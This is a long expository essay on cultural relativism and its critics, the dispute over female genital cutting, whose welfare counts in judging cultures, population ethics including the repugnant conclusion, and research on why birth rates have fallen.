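The anthropologist Ruth Benedict thought the variety of cultures should change how people understand morality. *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (Benedict, 1934) describes the island of Dobu, near New Guinea, where people suspected one another of poisoning and of stealing crops by magic. One man was cheerful and liked to help others, and his neighbours thought he was crazy. Among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific coast of Canada, a chief sent out a war party after his sister and niece failed to return from a journey. The warriors killed seven men and two children, none of whom had anything to do with the loss, and came home feeling good.

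Benedict concluded that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits". Her examples show that people can learn to approve of very different things, but not that approval makes an act right. The Kwakiutl raid is a difficult case for that view, since the victims' relatives presumably did not approve. Benedict allowed that researchers might find a minimum of right and wrong common to all peoples. She also thought that similar temperaments probably occur everywhere, so that every culture is hard on some people who would have done well in another. This gives an outsider a reason to ask how the helpful man on Dobu fared, as well as what his neighbours thought of him.

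Melville Herskovits, who like Benedict had studied under the anthropologist Franz Boas, applied relativism to politics. He wrote the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) for the United Nations commission that was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures. He also argued that a declaration based on Western values could not apply to everyone, since nobody had found a scientific technique for ranking cultures. Colonial governments had ruled millions of people on the theory that their ways of life were inferior, and he didn't want the declaration to help those governments.

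The warning was reasonable, but the argument has gaps. Being unable to rank cultures doesn't show that all of them deserve respect, because it is equally consistent with indifference to them. Herskovits also wrote that all existing ways of life "meet the test of survival", but Sparta met that test too until it fell. And he proposed a worldwide standard of his own, that people are free only when they live as their society defines freedom. By that standard, a helot could have been free only if he counted as a member of some society other than Sparta. Herskovits recognized the problem of oppressive governments, and suggested that their citizens could appeal to deeper values in their own culture.

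In *Cultural Relativism 2.0*, Brown (2008) describes how governments that violated human rights began to defend themselves in relativist terms. He also describes how feminist anthropologists showed that even small societies were full of conflicts between men and women, which made it harder to speak of what "the culture" valued. In the American Anthropological Association's *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), members accepted a duty to protest when any society denies people the chance to realise their "capacity for culture". They started from the Universal Declaration and added collective rights. Anthropology News' *AAA Committee for Human Rights Plans Third Declaration* (2014) calls the 1999 declaration an implicit response to the 1947 statement. But "capacity for culture" is vague. A girl whose parents teach her to live in seclusion is learning a culture, so an anthropologist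 would need another standard to say what she has lost.

In *Anti Anti-Relativism*, Clifford Geertz (1984) attacked relativism's critics without defending relativism. He compared himself to Americans who opposed the anti-communist campaigns of the Cold War but did not like the Soviet Union. He had met few people whom anthropology had left unable to tell right from wrong, and he worried far more about provincialism, the habit of taking the customs of one's own society for the natural order.

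Geertz particularly distrusted appeals to human nature. In 1978, well before *Sick Societies*, Edgerton had suggested that anthropologists who knew enough about human nature might be able to call an entire society deviant. Geertz objected that the idea of human nature is so elastic that Freudians, Marxists and Darwinians can each find their own theory in it. This is a strong objection to calling a form of marriage unnatural, but a weak one to saying that a diet without niacin makes people ill, and Geertz agreed that human beings are organisms with characteristics of their own. He also said he had strong views about what is commendable, but he didn't explain how to settle disagreements between his views and other people's.

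### Reformers, tolerance and divided cultures

Rachels and Rachels ask what would follow if a society's code determined what is right for its members. A woman who wondered whether India's caste system was just would only have to find out whether Indian society approved of it. Reformers who challenged the basic ideals of their society would always be wrong. The Pawnee chief who tried to abolish human sacrifice would have been mistaken because most Pawnee disagreed with him.

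Relativists can reply that a society's code consists of its fundamental standards, which its members may misunderstand. American opponents of slavery, for example, could be right by American standards even while outnumbered, because they could appeal to ideals of liberty that slaveholders also professed. This reply works only for reformers who can find support in values their opponents already hold, and under relativism any other reformer is still wrong by definition.

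Tolerance raises a similar difficulty for relativists. Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939 was intolerant, but it may have conformed to Nazi ideals. Rachels and Rachels suggest that relativists could still condemn it, because a culture's norms apply only within its own territory and the soldiers were in Poland. But the rule that visitors must follow local norms would then have to apply to everyone, including people whose own code rejects it, so relativists would have to accept at least one moral truth that doesn't depend on a culture.

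In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that relativism relies on treating cultures as far more unified than they are. Fauziya Kassindja's story, which Rachels and Rachels tell, is an example of disagreement within a culture. Her father, a businessman in Togo, opposed the genital cutting of girls and protected his four older daughters from it. When he died, an aunt took charge of Fauziya, then sixteen, arranged a marriage and prepared to have her cut. Other relatives helped her escape, and she eventually won asylum in the United States. Because her own family disagreed about cutting, "her culture's view" of it is hard to identify, and an outsider who defers to the aunt is siding with her against the relatives who opposed her.

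People also belong to several groups at once. A woman's religion may forbid abortion while most people in her country accept it, and a relativist has to say which code applies to her. One could make moral truth relative to each person, but then a society's code would no longer have any authority over its members. Moody-Adams also holds that even serious moral disagreements arise against a background of agreement. This makes it more likely that people in different societies can argue with one another, but it doesn't guarantee they will reach the same answer.

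### Wong's and Williams's narrower relativisms

Wong's own theory avoids most of these objections. He thinks the function of morality is to help people cooperate and to help individuals flourish. A code that does this badly is not an adequate morality, no matter who believes in it. For example, since most people are partly self-interested, cooperation needs some form of reciprocity, so that those who do good can expect some good in return. People also need close relationships, such as family ties, to become capable adults.

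These requirements rule out some moral codes but allow more than one. One society may give priority to individual rights and another to family and community, and both may be adequate. Wong calls this view pluralistic relativism. He also thinks some serious disagreements will always remain, so an adequate morality must include a willingness to live peacefully with people who disagree and to learn from them.

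Applied to whole cultures, this test sets a minimum standard but does not rank the cultures that meet it. Sparta fails because of how it treated the helots. Dobu would fail too if people there were as suspicious as Benedict believed, though later ethnographers have questioned that portrait. It is hard to decide what counts as flourishing, just as it is hard to set the minimum level of welfare that approval might require. A short definition permits customs that keep women out of paid work, but with a longer one, people who value obedience can say that Wong has put his own morality into the test.

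Williams, who proposed the critical theory test, limited relativism in another way. He called a confrontation with another outlook real if people could adopt that outlook without losing their grip on reality, and notional if they couldn't. Nobody today can become a medieval samurai, because the society that made that life possible has gone. Williams thought it inappropriate to call such a distant outlook just or unjust, a view he called the relativism of distance.

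This restriction protects very few living cultures from outside judgment. Kassindja moved from one society to another within days, and most peoples now trade, marry and argue with outsiders. The restriction seems doubtful even for the distant past. Modern Greeks cannot live as Spartans did, but that doesn't obviously prevent them from calling the secret killing of 2,000 helots unjust.

### How exposed each standard is

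An observer can measure genetic fitness or group survival without any moral agreement, but needs such agreement to call them good. The philosopher David Copp comes closest to supplying a value that all societies share. He argues that every society needs to maintain its population and its system of cooperation from one generation to the next, so it would be irrational for a society to choose a moral code that ignored this. Most peoples would probably agree, though the Shakers, who were celibate, did not.

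Survey ratings and reflective endorsement rely on the carriers' own judgment, which makes it harder to accuse outsiders of imposing theirs. But outsiders still choose the question, and in many places people don't regard the greatest possible happiness as an ideal. Outsiders also decide to count a daughter's answer as much as her grandfather's, which he may find absurd. Someone who believes faith is worth more when nobody questions it has reason to reject the test of reflective endorsement.

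A list of goods is the standard most open to challenge, because somebody has to write it, and Jaggar objected that Nussbaum had claimed too much authority to do so. In a 1993 essay, Nussbaum offered a defence based on experiences that all people have, such as fear, bodily appetite and the need to share out resources. Every society has to deal with these, so people everywhere can discuss how to deal with them well. She conceded that there may be more than one right answer. Answers can differ widely, as they do on appetite, where some traditions praise fasting and others feasting.

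The objection is weaker when the people who follow a custom defend it by its benefits. Rachels and Rachels note that defenders of genital cutting say it keeps wives faithful, prevents pregnancies outside marriage and makes families better off. An outsider who asks whether the custom really benefits people is using a standard its defenders already accept, although the two sides may disagree about what counts as a benefit.

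### The dispute over female genital cutting

The World Health Organization distinguishes four types of female genital cutting. Type I removes some or all of the external part of the clitoris, or only its hood. Type II also removes the inner labia, and Type III narrows the vaginal opening. Type IV covers all other forms, such as pricking. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that more than 230 million living girls and women had undergone one of these.

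The anthropologist Richard Shweder made the best-known argument for tolerating female genital cutting in "What about 'Female Genital Mutilation'?" (2000). He thought Western critics had accepted alarming medical claims on poor evidence, and relied on a 1999 review by Carla Makhlouf Obermeyer, who found few well-designed studies and concluded that serious complications were the exception. He also pointed out that women usually run the practice, and that many of them think it makes a girl's body cleaner, more beautiful and more fully female. Fuambai Ahmadu, an anthropologist from a Kono family of Sierra Leone, chose to undergo it as an adult and has said it did not spoil her sex life.

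Part of this dispute is about facts, and researchers have since learned more about them. In a study published in 2001, Linda Morison and colleagues examined more than 1,100 women in rural Gambia. Several supposed effects, including infertility, were no more common among cut women than among uncut women, but genital herpes and a common vaginal infection were more common. In 2006 a World Health Organization study group reported on 28,393 women who gave birth at hospitals and clinics in six African countries. Compared with uncut women, those with Type III were 31 per cent more likely to have a caesarean and 69 per cent more likely to bleed heavily after birth. Their babies were 55 per cent more likely to die at or soon after birth. For Type II the increases were 29, 21 and 32 per cent. For Type I they were small enough to be due to chance.

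Overall, the group estimated that cutting led to one or two extra deaths per 100 births. At that rate, 100 women who each had five babies would lose five to ten more babies than if they had not been cut. The study compared women who came to hospital, so the risks may differ for those who give birth at home. Cut and uncut women may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure. But a 2025 World Health Organization review of more than 75 studies also found higher risks of obstructed labour, haemorrhage, depression and post-traumatic stress.

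Campaigners have also exaggerated. Rachels and Rachels write that female genital cutting causes a permanent loss of sexual pleasure. Reviews of the research have found that cut women have, on average, more pain during sex and less desire and satisfaction, but many report pleasure and orgasm, perhaps because most of the clitoris lies inside the body. Shweder was right to question some claims, but his view that serious harm is rare no longer fits the evidence on Types II and III.

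Better medicine would not end the argument. Shweder would allow a nurse to prick a girl under anaesthetic if it left no lasting injury, and he asks why people who accept the circumcision of baby boys should object. Nussbaum objected in a 1999 essay that adults force cutting on children, who can't consent, and that the practice helps to keep women subordinate. The consent argument also applies to boys, and some critics, such as the philosopher Brian Earp, accept that conclusion. It doesn't apply to Ahmadu, who decided for herself. The subordination argument depends on what a custom means where people practise it, so it would be hard to use against a pricking that marks a girl as her brother's equal.

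People who share a culture also disagree among themselves. In 2013 UNICEF reported that in 19 of 29 countries, most girls and women thought female genital cutting should end, while in several others, including Mali, Guinea and Sierra Leone, most thought it should continue. If a mother in Mali supports cutting without knowing that it may endanger her grandchildren, her support is weak evidence that it serves her family. Telling her about the risk doesn't impose a foreign value on her, because she wants her grandchildren to live. Persuading her that her daughter should make the decision may require changing her values.

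As with footbinding, parents who want to stop may not be able to stop alone. In 1997 women in the Senegalese village of Malicounda Bambara publicly gave up cutting after taking a course on health and human rights with Tostan, an educational organisation. Demba Diawara, an imam from a nearby village, told Tostan that families there could not stop unless the villages they married into stopped too. He walked from village to village to discuss it with his relatives, and the next year thirteen villages made a joint declaration to stop.

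## Whose benefit should be counted?

The thirteen villages that promised in 1998 to stop cutting their daughters did so mostly for the benefit of girls who had no say in the matter, including girls not yet born. Any woman who made her living as a cutter lost her fees. Anyone who says the change served the villagers well is assuming that the girls' bodies matter more than the cutters' income, and that people who did not exist in 1998 matter too.

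All the standards depend on whose benefit is counted, because a custom can raise one family's fitness while lowering another's. The possible beneficiaries are the individuals now living in a culture, subgroups such as women or low castes, lineages, the group as a whole, outsiders, future generations and, on one view, the cultural variants themselves.

### Individuals and subgroups

Living individuals are the clearest case. They feel pain, want things, and can have or lack the things that some theories list as good for people, so every theory of welfare allows that their lives can go well or badly. A subgroup consists of some of these individuals, so a custom that harms women harms each woman it affects, and no separate entity beyond them. But an average across everyone can hide how a subgroup is doing, which is one reason to ask, as Merton did, for whom a custom is functional.

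Some Mosuo communities in south-western China trace descent through mothers, and others through fathers. The University of New Mexico's *UNM researchers find gender norms favoring women can reverse health gaps* reports that women had more hypertension and inflammation than men in the patrilineal communities, but less than men in the matrilineal ones. According to The Conversation's *Women's health is better when women have more control in their society*, women's rate of chronic inflammation in the matrilineal communities was about half the men's. A single average for each community would have hidden this reversal, although the gap between the sexes alone can't show whether women were healthier or men were sicker.

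India's average life expectancy also hides differences between social groups. Down To Earth's *India needs to monitor mortality disaggregated by social groups* describes a study of nine Indian states. Life expectancy was more than four years lower for Adivasis, who are Indigenous peoples, than for high-caste Hindus. It was more than three years lower for Dalits, whom other castes once treated as untouchable. Economic circumstances explained about half the gap. Caste could be responsible for more than the other half, since caste rules may be part of why these groups are poor.

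Good average treatment of a subgroup can hide bad treatment of a smaller group within it. A culture may treat women well on average but widows badly, or treat widows well only if they have sons. We could go on dividing until each subgroup had one member. Looking at subgroups is therefore a practical way to find individuals whom a culture treats badly, and doesn't add a new kind of beneficiary.

### Lineages and whole groups

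Among the Nuer, if a man dies without an heir, a kinsman may marry a woman in the dead man's name. Her children count as the dead man's, and his line continues. The kinsman, the woman and the children can all gain or lose from this arrangement. The lineage has no experiences or desires, so it is hard to see how it could gain. Some philosophers think the dead man's own life goes better if his wish for heirs comes true, but in that case the beneficiary is the dead man, not the lineage.

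Biologists say that lineages benefit from natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) distinguishes what selection acts on from what benefits in the long run. When predators catch the slower deer in a herd, selection acts on individual deer. But the biologist Richard Dawkins regards genes as the ultimate beneficiaries, because copies of them can last far longer than any deer. Benefiting in this sense means leaving copies, which tapeworms can do as well as people, so we can't infer anything about welfare from it.

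Groups such as churches and nations are harder to dismiss, because some have aims and make decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes two views of their interests. Dwight Newman holds that a group can have interests of its own, which lie in whatever makes its life as a group go better. Joseph Raz bases a group's rights on its members' shared interests, even if no single member's interest is weighty enough to impose a duty on others.

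The entry uses a football club to show what Raz's approach might miss. Dropping a weak player may be in the club's interest. As a member, he shares that interest, although he would personally rather play. So the club's interest seems to come first, and his interest as a member follows from it.

But a club can achieve its aims without benefiting anyone. Suppose it wins the league in a season that the players, staff and supporters all find miserable, and nobody is ever glad of the title. It is hard to say what good the victory did. A group's success seems to matter because people care about it or live better as a result, which favours Raz's view. It also helps to ask which people benefit. Okin worried about group rights partly because leaders who speak for a group may be protecting their own power over its women.

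The legal philosopher Denise Réaume points out that people can enjoy some goods only together, such as a shared language or a convivial party. Such goods require a group, but the individual members enjoy them, not the group itself.

A tradition might still have impersonal value, meaning that its survival is good even if it benefits nobody. If the last speaker of a language dies content, her children are happy speaking Spanish, and no one anywhere minds the loss, then anyone who thinks something bad has happened must appeal to impersonal value. Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, allows for this by distinguishing things that are ends in themselves from things that are intrinsically good. He treats individuals as ends in themselves and groups as ends in themselves only derivatively, but accepts that a group's activities may be intrinsically good. People who accept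 impersonal value still have to say how much human welfare they would give up for it, since few would let a child go hungry to preserve a tradition.

### Dennett's question

In *The Evolution of Culture*, Dennett (1999) takes up the lawyers' question *cui bono?*, or who benefits? He describes an ant that climbs a stalk of grass because a parasitic worm, the lancet fluke, has invaded its brain. The climb does the ant no good, but it helps the fluke, which can reproduce only inside an animal such as a sheep, which may swallow the ant along with the grass.

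Dennett suggests that cultural variants, which he calls memes after Dawkins, can use people as the fluke uses the ant. He imagines an early human who bangs on a log for no reason, and others who find themselves joining in. The banging might frighten away game and waste energy, but the habit could still spread because hearing it makes people copy it. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain spreads in much the same way.

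In Dennett's view, a meme's spread ultimately benefits the meme itself. He offers this as a perspective for comparing explanations, not as a bold claim about the facts, and he accepts that people often adopt things because they are useful. Like the organisms that live on or in an animal, memes may be parasites that lower their hosts' fitness, commensals that leave it unchanged, or mutualists that raise it, as a better fishhook does. People may also spread a meme without noticing it, or even while trying to get rid of it.

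A meme benefits only in the sense of having high cultural fitness. A chain letter isn't harmed when people throw it away, so memes shouldn't be counted when we add up who is better off. Dennett's three categories are also about fitness, in this case genetic fitness, so celibacy counts as a parasite even if a contented monk calls it the best thing in his life.

### Outsiders and people not yet born

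Outsiders can gain or lose from a culture. The Dinka lost land to the Nuer, and people all over the world enjoy music from other cultures. Raz thinks that outsiders' interest in a group's culture can even strengthen the group's right to protect it. It is legitimate to ask only whether a culture serves its carriers, but that question leaves outsiders out. A culture could serve its carriers very well by robbing their neighbours, so we would also need to consider its effects on the neighbours before calling it good.

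People who will be born later have no experiences yet, but unlike a lineage, they will have some. Broken glass left in a wood will cut a child in ten years just as badly as it would cut one tomorrow, and the later child's date of birth seems no reason to ignore her injury. Future people are still a difficult case because a culture affects how many of them there will be and who they are.

### Three cultures compared

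Suppose that we can measure welfare on a scale where 0 marks the point at which a life stops being worth living. Here are three cultures:

| Culture | People and their welfare | Average | Worst-off person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 at 8 and 20 at 2 | 6.8 | 2 | 680 |
| B | 100 at 6 | 6 | 6 | 600 |
| C | 150 at 5 | 5 | 5 | 750 |

A has the highest average. The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to care about averages. If you had to choose a culture without knowing which of its members you would be, with an equal chance of being any of them, and you wanted the highest expected welfare, you would choose A, where you would have a four in five chance of living at 8.

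B comes first if we judge a culture by its worst-off member. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who didn't know their own position would guard against the worst outcome, though he applied the idea to goods such as income and opportunity, not to welfare. A's twenty might be a low caste who do the dirty work for the other eighty, and they could fairly ask why their neighbours' comfort should make up for their hardship. But the principle is extreme, because it would also rank B above a culture in which 99 people lived at 8 and one lived at 5.9.

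A less extreme principle gives extra weight to the badly off. If B turned into A, eighty people would gain 2 units each (160 in total) and twenty would lose 4 each (80 in total). The two cultures tie if losses to the twenty count twice as much as gains to the eighty. Anyone who gives the losses more weight than that will prefer B, while still counting the majority's gains.

C has the highest total. We can see the reasoning by changing Harsanyi's gamble so that you might not exist. Suppose there are 150 possible people, and A and B have room for only 100 of them. If we count never existing as 0, your expected welfare is 750/150 = 5 in C, 680/150 ≈ 4.5 in A, and 600/150 = 4 in B. Critics will object that nobody is waiting to exist, so nobody loses by never existing.

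The total also depends on where zero is. If lives became worth living only at 1.5 on this scale, we would have to subtract 1.5 for each person, which would make A's total 530 and C's 525, so A would come first. Moving the zero can't change which culture has the highest average or whose worst-off member is best off. The Cantril ladder doesn't show where zero is, because its bottom step may be far below the point where life stops being worth living. Multiplying a country's ladder score by its population therefore doesn't give its total welfare.

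### When a culture affects who is born

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare altogether, and on the average view, it is better if it contains more welfare per person. Both views count everyone who ever lives. They give the same ranking for any two cultures of the same size, and both put A ahead of B. They differ about C because it has fifty more people.

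Person-affecting views instead hold that, in Derek Parfit's words, "what is bad must be bad for someone". Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Suppose the hundred people of B, who would all be alive either way, take up C's customs. Each loses 1 unit, and fifty more people are born with 5 units each. The total view counts a loss of 100 and a gain of 250. A person-affecting view counts only the loss, because the fifty would have missed nothing if they had never been conceived.

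But we can't assume for long that the same hundred people would be alive either way. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had waited a few months, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Marriage customs influence who marries whom and at what age, so after a few generations a new one will have produced an entirely different set of people. This creates what Parfit called the non-identity problem.

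The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Derek Parfit's example of a community that chooses to use up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the choice changes who meets and has children, so those who live in the worse times would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are worth living, the choice was not worse for them. And if something can be bad only when it is bad for someone, the choice was not bad, which is very hard to believe.

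Caste raises the same difficulty. A Dalit woman whose parents married because of caste rules probably owes her existence to those rules, so she can't say that she would have been better off if caste had never existed. She can still say that her neighbours would make her better off by letting her use the village well tomorrow, because the problem undermines only complaints about what people did before her conception.

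Some philosophers accept that choices like the community's are not wrong. David Boonin argues that we think otherwise because low welfare is usually a sign that someone is worse off than he would have been, and we forget that these cases are unusual. Gregory Kavka devised a case that makes this view harder to accept. A couple agree to conceive a child and sell it into slavery for 50,000 dollars. The child suffers but has a life worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child or none. By the same reasoning, the couple have done nothing wrong.

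Neutrality about making happy people is also hard to state consistently. It can't mean that a world with an extra child is exactly as good as the world without her. *Population axiology*, by Greaves, gives the philosopher John Broome's argument for this. If having a child who lives at welfare level 5 is exactly as good as not having her, and so is having the same child at level 100, then it doesn't matter which level she lives at. Other versions of neutrality count only people who exist now. These versions rate a blissful distant future and a hellish one as equally good, because nobody in either future exists now.

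The total and average views avoid the non-identity problem because they compare amounts of welfare regardless of whose it is. Both can imply that the community should have conserved its resources, but each has its own drawbacks.

### The repugnant conclusion

If only the total matters, enough people can make up for any fall in how well they live. A culture of 8,000 people at 0.1 has a total of 800, so it beats all three cultures in the table. Parfit called the general result the repugnant conclusion. In the version Ryberg (2019) quotes in *Repugnant Conclusion*, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are "barely worth living". The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already come close to this when he held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The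 Repugnant Conclusion*, that utilitarians should want population to grow beyond the point where average happiness is greatest.

The average view avoids this conclusion but implies stranger ones. Adding fifty people at 5 to culture A lowers its average from 6.8 to 6.2, while adding one person in agony, at −5, lowers it only to about 6.7. So on the average view, adding the person in agony is better than adding the fifty with good lives, an example of what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. The view also implies that if everyone's life is hellish, adding people whose lives are slightly less hellish is an improvement. And because the average includes the dead, whether a couple's happy child makes the world better could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

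The two views also differ greatly on how much the future matters. Greaves and Ord point out that the total view makes it extremely important for humanity to continue and expand, while the average view gives this almost no importance. Both views therefore have consequences for smaller families.

Critical-level views are meant to improve on the total view by subtracting a fixed amount for each person. With a critical level of 3, a life at 5 adds 2 to the value of the outcome, and a life at 1 subtracts 2. B and C then tie at 300, A ranks highest at 380, and no number of people at 0.1 can rank above any of them. But a huge population at 3.1 still can. Raising the critical level to 6 prevents this but brings back the sadistic conclusion, because adding fifty people at 5 would make the outcome worse by 50, while adding one person at −10 would make it worse by only 16.

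A two-step argument shows why we are unlikely to find a view without such drawbacks. In the first step, culture B's hundred people stay at 6, and another hundred are added at 2. The newcomers are glad to be alive and harm nobody, so this doesn't seem to make things worse. In the second step, everyone lives at 4.1 instead. The total rises from 800 to 820 and the inequality disappears, which seems better. So two hundred people at 4.1 are better than one hundred at 6. If we keep repeating the two steps, we arrive at an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

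Gustaf Arrhenius and others have turned arguments of this kind into theorems. Budolfson and Spears explain in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (2022) that nobody can avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up some other principle. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer accept the conclusion and argue that it seems repugnant only because of biases in how we think about such cases. Many others reject the first of the two steps, but they then have to explain how a hundred people who are glad to be alive and take nothing from anyone could make the world worse.

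## What do the standards say about falling birth rates?

Smaller families affect how well people live, how many people there are, and which groups leave the most descendants. People may disagree about whether falling birth rates are good because they judge by different effects.

### How far birth rates have fallen

The demographic transition is the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones as a society modernises. Deaths usually fall first, so the population grows quickly until births fall too. Replacement fertility is the number of births per woman that would keep a population the same size in the long run without migration. It is about 2.1 in rich countries, but AEI's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think* puts it nearer 2.2 for the world, because in some countries more young women die and some parents abort female fetuses.

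Demographers call the fall in birth rates to replacement level the first demographic transition and any further fall the second, as Itao (2026) explains in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*. The second is associated with later childbearing, less marriage and more interest in education and self-realisation. In some countries both happened within a lifetime, but they need to be judged separately because a woman who has two children instead of six still replaces herself and her partner, unlike a woman who has one.

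*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that the world average fell from about 5 births per woman in 1950 to a little above 2 today. Two-thirds of people live in countries where the average is below 2. Rates vary widely between countries. PRB's *Beyond the Headlines* gives 6.0 for Chad and 4.1 for Africa as a whole, while Colombia is at 1.06, Singapore at 0.87 and South Korea at around 0.8.

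According to the United Nations (2024), the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline. In a paper circulated in August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that global fertility is already below the replacement rate. They expect the population to peak much earlier, at about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. In recent data, 37 countries had about 1.65 million fewer births than the United Nations had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent.

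Total fertility rates can mislead because they combine the birth rates of women of different ages in a single year. If couples put off having children, the rate drops even if they eventually have as many as their parents did. Geruso and Spears therefore also look at how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. Where that number has fallen low, it has not recovered. Government payments can raise births in a particular year without changing the lifetime number much, since a couple may just have a child in 2026 instead of 2028.

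### Why families became smaller

Most animals raise more young when food is plentiful, but people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) compares the evolutionary explanations for this.

One explanation is evolutionary mismatch. Our ancestors evolved to want sex and status, not a particular number of children, and contraception now lets people have sex without having children. This helps explain why people aren't driven to have as many children as they could, but not why births fell when they did. American birth rates fell sharply in the nineteenth century without modern contraceptives. In Albania, births per woman fell from about 6.5 in 1960 to 2.0 in 2002, although the country banned contraception until 1992 (Aitken 2024, *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*). Couples who want fewer children can often use withdrawal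 or abstinence instead.

Parents may want fewer children because each child now benefits more from what they invest. In a market economy, schooling greatly increases what a child can earn, and parents can pay for more of it if they have two children than if they have six. Some evolutionary theorists think this strategy eventually produces more descendants, because well-placed children and grandchildren are better able to raise families of their own. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan makes the weaker claim that people evolved to seek wealth and status for their families because, for most of human history, these led to more surviving children. In his view, people still seek them even where they no longer lead to more descendants.

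Boyd and Richerson emphasise prestige. Far fewer people can become judges or company directors than parents, and those who postpone having children have an advantage in the competition. Others notice successful people and copy them without knowing which habits made them successful, so they may copy their small families too. This still leaves open why prestigious people had small families in the first place.

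Lesley Newson and colleagues look instead at who talks to whom. Relatives share genes, so they may encourage one another to have children slightly more than friends do. In a village where most conversation is between relatives, this slight bias could keep families large. Schools, towns and workplaces surround people with non-relatives, so they hear less of this encouragement. Colleran objects that relatives' influence on births varies widely.

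These accounts are hard to choose between because they often predict the same behaviour. An educated woman may have only one child because she is saving for his university fees, because she is following her colleagues' example, or because she has no aunts around to urge her to have another. Colleran suggests that different causes may explain how small families began, spread and persisted.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's results make all the usual explanations for falling birth rates harder to accept. According to their abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They blame modernity itself, which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. That seems plausible, but "modernity" is so broad that it is hard to say what evidence would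 count against it. They note that small changes in behaviour have large effects. If half the women in a generation have one child fewer, the average number of children per woman drops from 1.8 to 1.3.

### How schooling could spread small families

Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman built a model, which Colleran describes, in which small families spread as a side effect of education. It has four steps:

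1. Children learn from their parents how much to value education. Parents who value it highly are slightly better at passing on their view, so it becomes more common.
2. As average education rises, children learn more from teachers and other adults and less from their parents.
3. Some adults prefer small families. They have fewer children, so their preference would die out if people learned it only from their parents.
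4. Once children learn enough from other adults, the preference can spread anyway.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows where the balance tips. Suppose one adult in ten prefers small families and these adults have 20 per cent fewer children than everyone else. Their children make up only 8.16 per cent of the next generation. But suppose two teachers in ten share the preference, perhaps because long training delayed their own families. If a share m of children copy a teacher and the rest copy their parents, the share of the next generation that prefers small families is

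0.0816 × (1 − m) + 0.2 × m

When 5 per cent of children copy teachers, this comes to 8.8 per cent, so the preference for small families is dying out. When 40 per cent do, it comes to 12.9 per cent and the preference is spreading. The preference begins to spread when about 15.5 per cent of children copy teachers. This doesn't require anyone to argue for small families. Parents who push their children to do well at school unintentionally help to spread the preference.

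Later models by other researchers added conformity and contact between groups. In these models, small families spread more slowly where people conform to a norm of large ones. Contact with neighbours can also spread small families to a less educated group that would have had too little schooling to adopt them if it had lived alone. This is consistent with the recent falls in births among less educated women, but so is cheaper contraception. The models also reproduce the delay between the fall in deaths and the fall in births, provided that education helps people live longer. Their main weakness is the assumption about teachers. Colleran notes that such models generally work only if high-status people already have fewer children, so they explain how small families spread but not how they began.

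### Can low fertility last?

People who want large families have more children, and children tend to resemble their parents. Martin Kolk and colleagues asked whether this must eventually bring birth rates back up. In their first model, children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, and the preference for large families always comes to dominate.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 adults belong to families that average 1.5 births per woman and 20 to families that average 3. Suppose also, for simplicity, that two births per woman is replacement. The next generation has 60 people from small families and 30 from large ones, and the one after that has 45 of each. In the third generation, people from large families outnumber the others by two to one, the average has risen to 2.5 births and the population is growing again.

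The outcome changes if enough children leave the large-family group. If 40 per cent of the children of large families have small families themselves, the next generation has 18 people in the large-family group and 72 in the other. The ratio is still one to four, and it stays there indefinitely while the population shrinks by a tenth each generation.

In Kolk and colleagues' second model, people can acquire many preferences that their parents didn't have. Low fertility can then persist, but only while new ways of life that go with small families keep appearing quickly. Nobody knows how long they will keep doing so. Birth rates have been falling in religious as well as secular societies, which suggests that children from large families do not very reliably keep their parents' preferences.

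### Descendants of 14,000 Swedes

If small families had a reproductive advantage in later generations, people who had few children would eventually have more grandchildren or great-grandchildren. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this using data on about 14,000 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They recorded the size and social position of the family each person was born into and used national registers to trace that person's descendants up to 2009.

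Children from small families got better school marks, were more likely to go to university and earned more. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off. It faded over the generations but was still detectable among the original parents' great-grandchildren. Parents' family size accounted for 2.0 per cent of the variation in their children's education, 1.1 per cent in their grandchildren's and 0.3 per cent in their great-grandchildren's.

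Small families brought no comparable gain in reproduction. Their later descendants were no more likely to survive or marry, and did not have more children. Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness. They worked out how many more children each living descendant could expect, weighted that number by relatedness (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and so on) and added up the results. Fitness rose steadily with the number of children a person had, even among the largest families, with a correlation of 0.84.

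This is strong evidence against the idea that small families are a way of leaving more descendants, and it fits Kaplan's weaker claim. The evidence comes from one part of one country with a generous welfare state, and Goodman and colleagues call for similar studies elsewhere. Wealth might also protect a lineage in a future famine that the registers don't cover. But modellers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which families with few, late births outlast the others.

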